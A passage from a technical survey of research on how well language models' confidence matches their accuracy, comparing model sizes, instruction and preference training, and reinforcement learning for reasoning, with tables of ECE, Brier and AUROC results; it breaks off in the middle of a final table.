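P(True) applies to a particular answer, whereas P(IK), the trained "I know" predictor, is computed from the question alone. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and added the question to the training data once per answer, labeled "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. They then fine-tuned the whole model, with a small extra output added, to predict these labels.

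The 52-billion-parameter model was tested after training on TriviaQA alone, and again after training on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions. Neither training set included GSM8K. For the AUROC, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
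|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the most striking case of good discrimination with poor calibration. A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic reduced the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

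When Kadavath and colleagues trained the predictor on TriviaQA alone, its AUROC on three other tasks (arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions) generally rose with model size. On TriviaQA itself, the smallest models had the largest calibration errors.

The predictor also responded to information in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised its P(IK) to 78%, though it had not been trained on questions with source documents.

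These results could arise if the predictor only recognised hard questions, without any special access to what the model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46%, compared with 41% on those that only B answered correctly. B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The predictors therefore picked up something specific to each model, though the differences were only 5 and 7 percentage points.

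They also swapped the training data, so that each model learned to predict the other's successes. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Most of the predictive power was therefore available to either model.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less evidence of self-knowledge. For predicting whether an answer was correct, a model's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answer. The stronger model's advantage could have come from knowing the right answers, so the researchers also removed the answers being judged from the prompt. They still found little sign that models predicted their own correctness better than that of other models. A rise in AUROC with size may therefore reflect better knowledge of the subject and of which questions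 are hard. This knowledge is still useful for flagging errors, but another capable model could flag many of the same ones.

### Smaller public models and longer training

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the size comparison with Pythia, a family of eight open base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. When the models predicted the next token in ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and fell only slightly as size increased. Accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size when the models predicted the names of people, places and other entities in Wikipedia passages.

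Training length had a similar effect. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, ECE on ordinary text dropped early and then levelled off, while accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory that calibration is a by-product of predicting text. A small or half-trained model can be calibrated on ordinary text if its confidence is low where its accuracy is low. Increasing model size or training length seems to improve calibration more on tasks that are less like ordinary text prediction, which may also explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration when base models answered directly.

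On MMLU, all the Pythia models scored only slightly above chance, yet ECE fell steadily with size because their confidence became lower and less spread out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of their own limits. But chance accuracy on a four-option test is 25%, so a model that guesses with 45% confidence has an ECE of 0.20, and one that guesses with 30% confidence has an ECE of 0.05. The second model's confidence is less misleading, but it may be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Without AUROC, the Pythia trend on MMLU is evidence only of more modest confidence.

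ECE can also fall with size if models of every size state about 90% confidence and accuracy rises towards that figure. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size while accuracy rose towards it. A chart of ECE against size could therefore look the same whether confidence fell or accuracy rose.

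One exception to the trend was the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose ECE on MMLU fell during most of training but rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suspected overfitting but had no later checkpoints to test this. In two other base families, OPT and Llama 2, calibration improved steadily with size. The original LLaMA had outliers and did not show this steady improvement.

*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer exception. It tested multilingual models in several languages after fine-tuning them on English reading-comprehension questions. The paper concludes that calibration improves with size, but its figures for the XLM-R model family show the reverse. Going from 125 million to 355 million parameters raised ECE from 0.12 to 0.22 on one test and from 0.15 to 0.20 on another, although accuracy rose on both.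 The result provides little evidence about base models, because these models were fine-tuned in one language and then tested in others, but it shows that better accuracy need not bring better calibration.

### Longer answers and generated text

Most of this evidence comes from answers that are a letter, a word or a short phrase. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) also tested longer answers in *LITCAB*. For phrases and sentences, they calculated a model's confidence from its token probabilities, corrected for length. For paragraphs, they used GPT-3.5 to split the text into claims and match each claim to the words that expressed it. They then calculated the model's confidence in each claim from the probabilities of those words, and used GPT-4 to check most of the claims against Wikipedia.

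Averaging their results over the tasks of each length gives the following ECE values for the base models in the two LLaMA families and for GPT2-XL, a much older and smaller base model.

| Model | Phrases (3 tasks) | Sentences (2 tasks) | Paragraphs (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 0.056 | 0.052 | not tested |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
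| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that size improves calibration on short answers but not necessarily on longer ones. The evidence about longer answers comes from the original LLaMA family, since the larger Llama 2 model did slightly better at all three lengths. The LLaMA result is also hard to attribute to size alone, because the 30-billion model was compressed, with most of its numbers stored at very low precision, while the smaller models were not. Compression may itself affect confidence. The averages also combine widely varying results. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short answers, the 30-billion model had the worst ECE of the three LLaMA models.

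GPT2-XL had the lowest average ECE, and Liu and colleagues describe it as better calibrated than the larger models, but it was rarely correct. On Natural Questions, only 6% of the more confident half of its answers were correct, compared with 47% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A model with such low accuracy can get a low ECE by having low confidence in every answer, so ranking models by ECE can be misleading when their accuracies are far apart.

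Among LLaMA models tested on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.133 at 13 billion parameters to 0.052 at 30 billion, but accuracy among the more confident half of answers also fell, from 56% to 46%. Someone who used confidence to select that half would have gotten more wrong answers from the larger model.

Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that entropy calibration improves very slowly with scale when models generate open-ended text. They tested base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had them continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty at each step grew as they wrote, although their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The models appear to accumulate small errors that make their text less and less like anything in their training data.

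Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which calibration error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent that averaged about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. With these exponents, making a model ten times larger reduces the error by only about 11% for prose but by half for code. They also give the example of an exponent of −0.10, at which cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

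The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did better, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, compared with roughly 0 and −0.2 for Llama 2 and Pythia. Cao and colleagues speculate that cleaner and less varied data late in pretraining explains the difference, but only Pythia's developers have published full training details. These figures concern whether a model's uncertainty matches its loss over a long text, so they do not conflict with good calibration on short factual answers. But they suggest that good calibration on single answers may not carry over to long ones.

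### What the size comparisons isolate

Kadavath et al. and Pythia each kept the training text constant across model sizes. Larger models still take more computation to train on the same text, and developers usually give them more data as well. Pythia's saved checkpoints allow the effect of training length to be separated from that of size. Comparisons between families such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 are much less able to isolate the effect of a single factor.

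Most of these models are also far smaller than today's leading ones, and many were wrong most of the time on harder tasks. The results therefore mostly cover models still learning to answer questions at all, and provide little evidence about models that already answer most questions correctly. For those models, the main concern is whether confidence can identify the few remaining errors.

The broader literature often treats it as established that calibration improves with size. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence became slightly more robust to changes in wording as size increased, but not consistently across methods and models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) claims that larger models tend to be better calibrated, but its evidence is the models' average uncertainty, which cannot establish calibration unless it is compared with their accuracy.

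More recent studies that report AUROC by size were not limited to base models, and their results disagree. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, then stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 from 7 to 72 billion, with no steady rise. Each result came from 200 questions, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the study could have missed a small improvement. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), a ranking measure similar to AUROC also stayed flat as size increased, although accuracy rose. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), by contrast, the best method had an AUROC of 0.77 on a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and 0.84 on one with 120 billion, though the two models came from different developers.

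*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed differences in accuracy by comparing three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on questions to which all three gave the same answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model had 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones, but the Brier score worsened with each increase in size. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The selection also limits the comparison, because it keeps the mistakes that all three models share and discards those that a larger model has corrected.

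## Instruction and preference training compared before and after

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They show GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI grouped the options A to D by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The plot nearly followed the diagonal that marks perfect calibration before post-training but clearly departed from it afterwards, and ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

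The charts count all four options, including the three wrong ones, so the average error can be small even when a model is overconfident in the answers it chooses. A model that always puts 100% on its choice and is right 85% of the time is overconfident by 15 points in the options it chooses. The three options it rejects, at 0%, are each correct 5% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The average gap over the four options is 7.5 points. If OpenAI calculated ECE from the plotted groups, GPT-4's error of 0.074 after post-training was about as large as this model's.

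The GPT-4 report doesn't disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training method, so outsiders can't tell which part of post-training worsened its calibration. It also gives no AUROC for the model before or after post-training.

### Repair with a single temperature

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in what they called "a quick experiment" on chat models, which they had made by training their own base models on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The chat models' probabilities were badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Because the same temperature worked for all three, the result is stronger evidence than if they had fitted one for each.

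The repair suggests that preference training mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities, as expected in theory when the reward favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability. Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar result on gender bias, where a preference-trained model scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. But they tested only one training recipe, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

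### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Both studies compared a base model with a finished chat model, so neither could show which training stage was responsible. Zhu and colleagues examined the stages separately, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned it on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, two sets of example requests and replies. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 seed tasks, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's 11,000. Zhu's team cut the sets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. They then measured ECE from token probabilities on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU.

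Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in almost every run calibration got worse with more epochs. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch but soon lost this advantage. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so most of the change in calibration must have come from changes in confidence. Zhu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA, later epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

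They suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so similar, and a plot of the replies shows tighter clusters for Alpaca than for OpenAssistant. But the two sets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

Preference training then did no significant further harm to calibration. Zhu and colleagues started from the model trained on Alpaca for three epochs, built a reward model from replies that GPT-4 had ranked, and ran three epochs of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their setup weakens this as evidence that preference training is harmless, because they ran PPO with LoRA, which they had just found to protect calibration, and applied it to a model that was already badly calibrated.

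Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mistral-7B, where most of the damage to calibration appeared after preference training with DPO. Model size can't explain the disagreement, since both base models have about 7 billion parameters. The way confidence was measured might explain it, because Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers and Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token. Repeated passes over a small dataset are another likely reason, since they can lower the training loss without lowering the loss on new text. The studies also differed in how much they allowed preference training to change the model. The results suggest that either stage can damage calibration and that neither is to blame in general.

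Fine-tuning does not always worsen calibration, either. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared visual question-answering models before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration worsened on some datasets but improved on more. One of the model families, LLaVA, is built on a language model that had already been instruction-tuned, so its "before" version is not a base model in the sense used for text models.

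### Six recent models and the effect of size

The broadest recent comparison is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. For each model, it compared the base version, the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version in its usual chat format. "Instruction-tuned" here covers everything the developer did after pretraining.

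| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Chat ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 89% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 82% |
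| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | about 100% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 96% |

Post-training raised accuracy and ECE in all six. On average, post-training added 13 points to ECE and the chat format added almost 3 more, so the format is a minor cause of the increase in ECE.

In each family the larger chat model has the lower ECE, but it also makes fewer errors, and an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. The last column, which takes this into account, barely changes with size within a family but varies a great deal between developers. The larger models are therefore better calibrated after post-training mostly because they make fewer errors (the always-90% effect).

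This calculation assumes that the scores cover only the answer each model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but the smaller Gemma model, with 58% accuracy, could not then have the Brier score of 0.416 that they report. A model with complete confidence in its chosen answers would get almost exactly that score if only those answers were scored. Scoring only the chosen answers also means that these ECE values are not comparable with GPT-4's.

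### Why post-training raises confidence

One proposed cause is that reward models give higher rewards to replies that sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected reply. They made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the reply was a preferred or a rejected one. When rejected replies carried high scores and preferred replies carried low ones, the reward models ranked the rejected reply first far more often than without the scores.

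To test whether this bias in reward models affects the models trained with them, Leng and colleagues ran PPO twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one corrected for the bias. Both runs used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. With Llama3-8B answering directly, the correction lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.12 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and from 0.10 to 0.03 on SciQ, a science question set. Because the prompts were the same, the difference probably comes from the reward model.

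A second explanation is that reward training concentrates the model's outputs on whatever earns the most reward. The temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used to repair calibration supports a mild version of this, in which the alternatives lose probability but keep their order. Adjusting the temperature would not undo the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe if training had also changed which option is most probable.

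Models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Averaged over the six chat models on MMLU, confidence in an answer in the assistant's turn was 16 points higher when measured by P(True), 18 points higher when stated as a percentage, and 27 points higher when given on a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

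The models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and the model's confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. With the options in the user's turn, the total was still between 135% and 243%. The bias therefore seems to come from an answer's role in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also list sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, among the causes of poor calibration, but sycophancy alone would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

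This bias cannot explain the higher ECE in the table above, because the researchers read those probabilities before the model had given any answer. It matters when a developer asks the model for its confidence after it has answered. The developer can easily correct for it by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, which lowered average ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method.

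### Asking for a number instead

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, the model might still state a sensible confidence when asked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five chat models, using about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and the 817 in TruthfulQA. Most of these models did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. In effect, they compared stated confidence with sample agreement, though later papers often cite the result as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability.

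Each cell below gives ECE values for sample agreement, stated confidence in a single guess, and stated confidence when the model first lists four guesses with a probability for each.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.14 / 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.20 |
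| Claude 1 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.37 |
| Claude 2 | 0.09 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.35 / 0.27 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 0.15 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.23 |

Stated confidence in a single guess did better than sample agreement in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. The large gains on SciQ and TruthfulQA came from having the model list alternatives, which lowers its confidence in its top guess. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

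The advantage shrinks when the measure depends on ranking. Tian and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy over subsets that grew from the most confident answers to the full set. On this measure, stated confidence in one guess beat sample agreement in only 8 of 15 comparisons. For Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA, stated confidence halved ECE but worsened the ranking measure from 0.87 to 0.79.

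Later results on open models suggest that instruction and preference training also worsens the calibration of stated confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, average ECE was 0.39 for the six base models and 0.61 for their chat versions. On the same answers, the average ECE of P(True), which comes from token probabilities, rose from 0.10 to 0.29. P(True) was better calibrated than the stated percentage in all six chat models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also found stated confidence far above token probability.

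These results don't strictly contradict Tian and colleagues. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a model that always gives 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's best guesses. Their finding holds for several 2023 commercial models on short factual questions, but not for preference-trained models in general.

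### Does the ranking survive?

Post-training is a more serious problem if it disrupts how a model's answers rank by confidence, in addition to inflating that confidence. A developer can correct inflated confidence by rescaling, but rescaling cannot restore the ranking.

Sharpening from training can do more harm to confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers than to confidence measured by token probabilities. If training sharpens a 70/30 split between two answers to 89/11, temperature scaling can recover the original token probabilities. But the chance that ten sampled answers all match the favourite rises from about 3% to about 32%. Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of ten out of ten, because the other answer has a count of zero. Many questions that used to have different levels of agreement now share the same perfect score, so the score can't separate the right answers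 from the wrong ones among them.

Tian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After they fitted a temperature to ChatGPT's sample agreement, ECE on TruthfulQA fell only from 0.45 to 0.32. Stated confidence can saturate in the same way if the model gives 100% for almost every answer.

Few studies directly measure ranking before and after preference training. OpenAI, Zhu and colleagues, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE or Brier scores for their comparisons, but not AUROC. Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and found that preference training generally worsened both ECE and their ranking measure. That measure also depends on accuracy, so the worse score is only indirect evidence of lost discrimination.

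Leng and colleagues report AUROCs, but only for stated confidence and only for two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison isolates preference training. Each cell gives the AUROC before PPO, after ordinary PPO, and after PPO with an uncorrected reward model in which some prompts asked for a confidence score.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
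|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct answer | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.63 / 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, direct answer | 0.57 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.61 |

Ordinary PPO raised AUROC in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, and the average change was close to zero. The largest changes were about 0.04, on SciQ. Each model gave only about 120 wrong answers there, so the standard error of a single AUROC is nearly 0.03, and even these changes may be noise. On three further tests (TruthfulQA, an object-counting task and professional exam questions), the Llama model's AUROC moved by no more than 0.023. Leng and colleagues' Llama results do not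 support their summary that ordinary PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC.

These results also include a clear case of ECE improving because accuracy rose, while the model got no better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. On grade-school maths problems answered step by step, ordinary PPO lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.44 to 0.26 and raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 98% before and nearly 100% after.

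PPO with confidence prompts was worse for ranking. It lowered AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by 0.04 on average, and left the Llama model's direct answers at or close to chance. In ordinary PPO, the prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model could rarely reward high ones. Once the scores were part of the reply, a reward model that gave higher rewards for high scores could train the model to give them everywhere. The stated scores became less able to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, though the models' token probabilities may have kept some of that information.

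None of the models discriminated well before PPO, when their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.65, so the results provide little evidence about how preference training affects a model with good discrimination.

### Training calibration back in

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the aligned model further on questions with known answers from the domain where it will be used. They call a model "calibratable" if it is below their critical accuracy, and they argue that fine-tuning can restore such a model's calibration without reducing its accuracy. If further training pushes accuracy above that point, they add a penalty on calibration error to the training loss to keep the error low while the model improves.

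Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward. One of their methods is the corrected reward model, which they trained to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the confidence score $s$ before grading, obtains a reward $\hat r$, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

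A reply that scores one point above average gains a point if the model stated full confidence and loses a point if it stated none. Below average, high confidence lowers the reward and low confidence raises it. This removes the blanket preference for high stated confidence, but it is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the reply will probably beat the average and 0% otherwise.

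Both methods usually lowered ECE, but their effect on AUROC was inconsistent. With the Llama model's direct answers on CommonsenseQA, the adjusted reward cut ECE from 0.17 after ordinary PPO to 0.05, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. On SciQ, it cut ECE from 0.07 to 0.03, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.59. The corrected reward model raised AUROC on Mistral's step-by-step answers, from 0.52 to 0.60 on the maths problems and from 0.58 to 0.66 on SciQ. On Mistral's direct answers to SciQ, it lowered ECE to 0.01, but AUROC was 0.51.

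## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and distillation

Developers train current models to reason by having them write out long working before giving a final answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, without grading the working. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so a right answer scores 0.25 above it and a wrong one 0.75 below it (before a rescaling step). Training makes every token of the above-average answers more likely, including the working.

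This reward encourages guessing, but it has no term for stated confidence, and the model usually doesn't state its confidence during training. Any change in stated confidence is therefore a side effect, and studies disagree about its direction.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards. One run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other used 15,000 maths problems. For two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed at least one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. After training, they asked each model to state its confidence, both on its training task and on unrelated tests.

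| Training task and test | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 | 0.54, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.50 |
| Maths, three maths tests | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 | 0.56, 0.47 |
| Maths, five other tests | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.53, 0.52 |

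According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE got worse only on the six unrelated tests. On HotpotQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93% before training and essentially 100% after, since the ECE after training, 0.37, equals the error rate. On the other six tests, confidence rose by about the same amount but accuracy hardly changed, so ECE rose. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which indicates that stated confidence went from nearly useless to useless for finding errors.

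The trained model's token probabilities still gave some information about whether its answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method in the study, despite an ECE of 0.36. On maths, the AUROC was only 0.52. Damani's team note that a model usually settles on an answer during its working, after which it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1.

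*Know When You're Wrong* compares training methods more directly, applying three to the same model, Qwen3-4B, with the same data from seven tasks. For the four tasks that asked for a label, confidence was the probability of the model's label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For maths and trivia, the model judged its own answer by replying yes or no, and confidence was the probability of "yes", much like P(True). The figures below are averages over the seven tasks.

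| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the effect of adding more. The experiment shows more clearly that supervised fine-tuning repaired the calibration of a reinforcement-trained model and improved its discrimination on all seven tasks. The fine-tuning data included labelled examples of the model's own right and wrong answers, and the paper has no tests on unfamiliar tasks.

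GRPO also rewarded the yes-or-no judgements as right or wrong, so the best policy was again to give the likelier reply every time, with no intermediate confidence. The results on TriviaQA closely match this policy. When the answers were sorted from least to most confident and split into ten equal groups, the fifth group averaged 1% confidence but 44% accuracy, and the sixth averaged 96% confidence but 67% accuracy. The top four groups all averaged 100% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%.

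Even so, GRPO raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.869. The confidence scores still differed slightly, so a program could use them to rank the answers, but a user would see only scores rounded to 0% or 100%.

The loss of intermediate confidence values also makes thresholds hard to use. In a test on trivia questions, the starting model could look up documents when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, compared with 2% to 84% for the supervised version. But when both models used lookups at a similar rate of about 20%, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for the starting model and 8.3 for the supervised one. Supervised training therefore gave much finer control over how often the model looked things up, but only slightly improved its choice of questions.

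### Long working and stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared released reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model worked through a question, considered how sure it was and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second. NonambigQA is a set of factual questions that each have one clear meaning.

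| Models and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| Same pair, NonambigQA | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| Same pair, NonambigQA | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |
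| Same pair, NonambigQA | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 |

The reasoning models did better on both measures even where they were less accurate, so the always-90% effect can't explain this. Yoon's team found that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 settings. That count may be unreliable, because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures on every test, probably through a copying error. The table above leaves both out.

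In the three remaining settings, all multiple-choice tests, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. On these tests, ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one. A missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, and a user could act on the difference between 85% and 95%, although Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned.

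To find where the gain arises, they stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On the two factual tests, the reasoning models' calibration and AUROC generally improved as their reasoning progressed, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. They also had GPT-4.1 remove one element at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for a new answer and confidence level.

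| Working shown to the model | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
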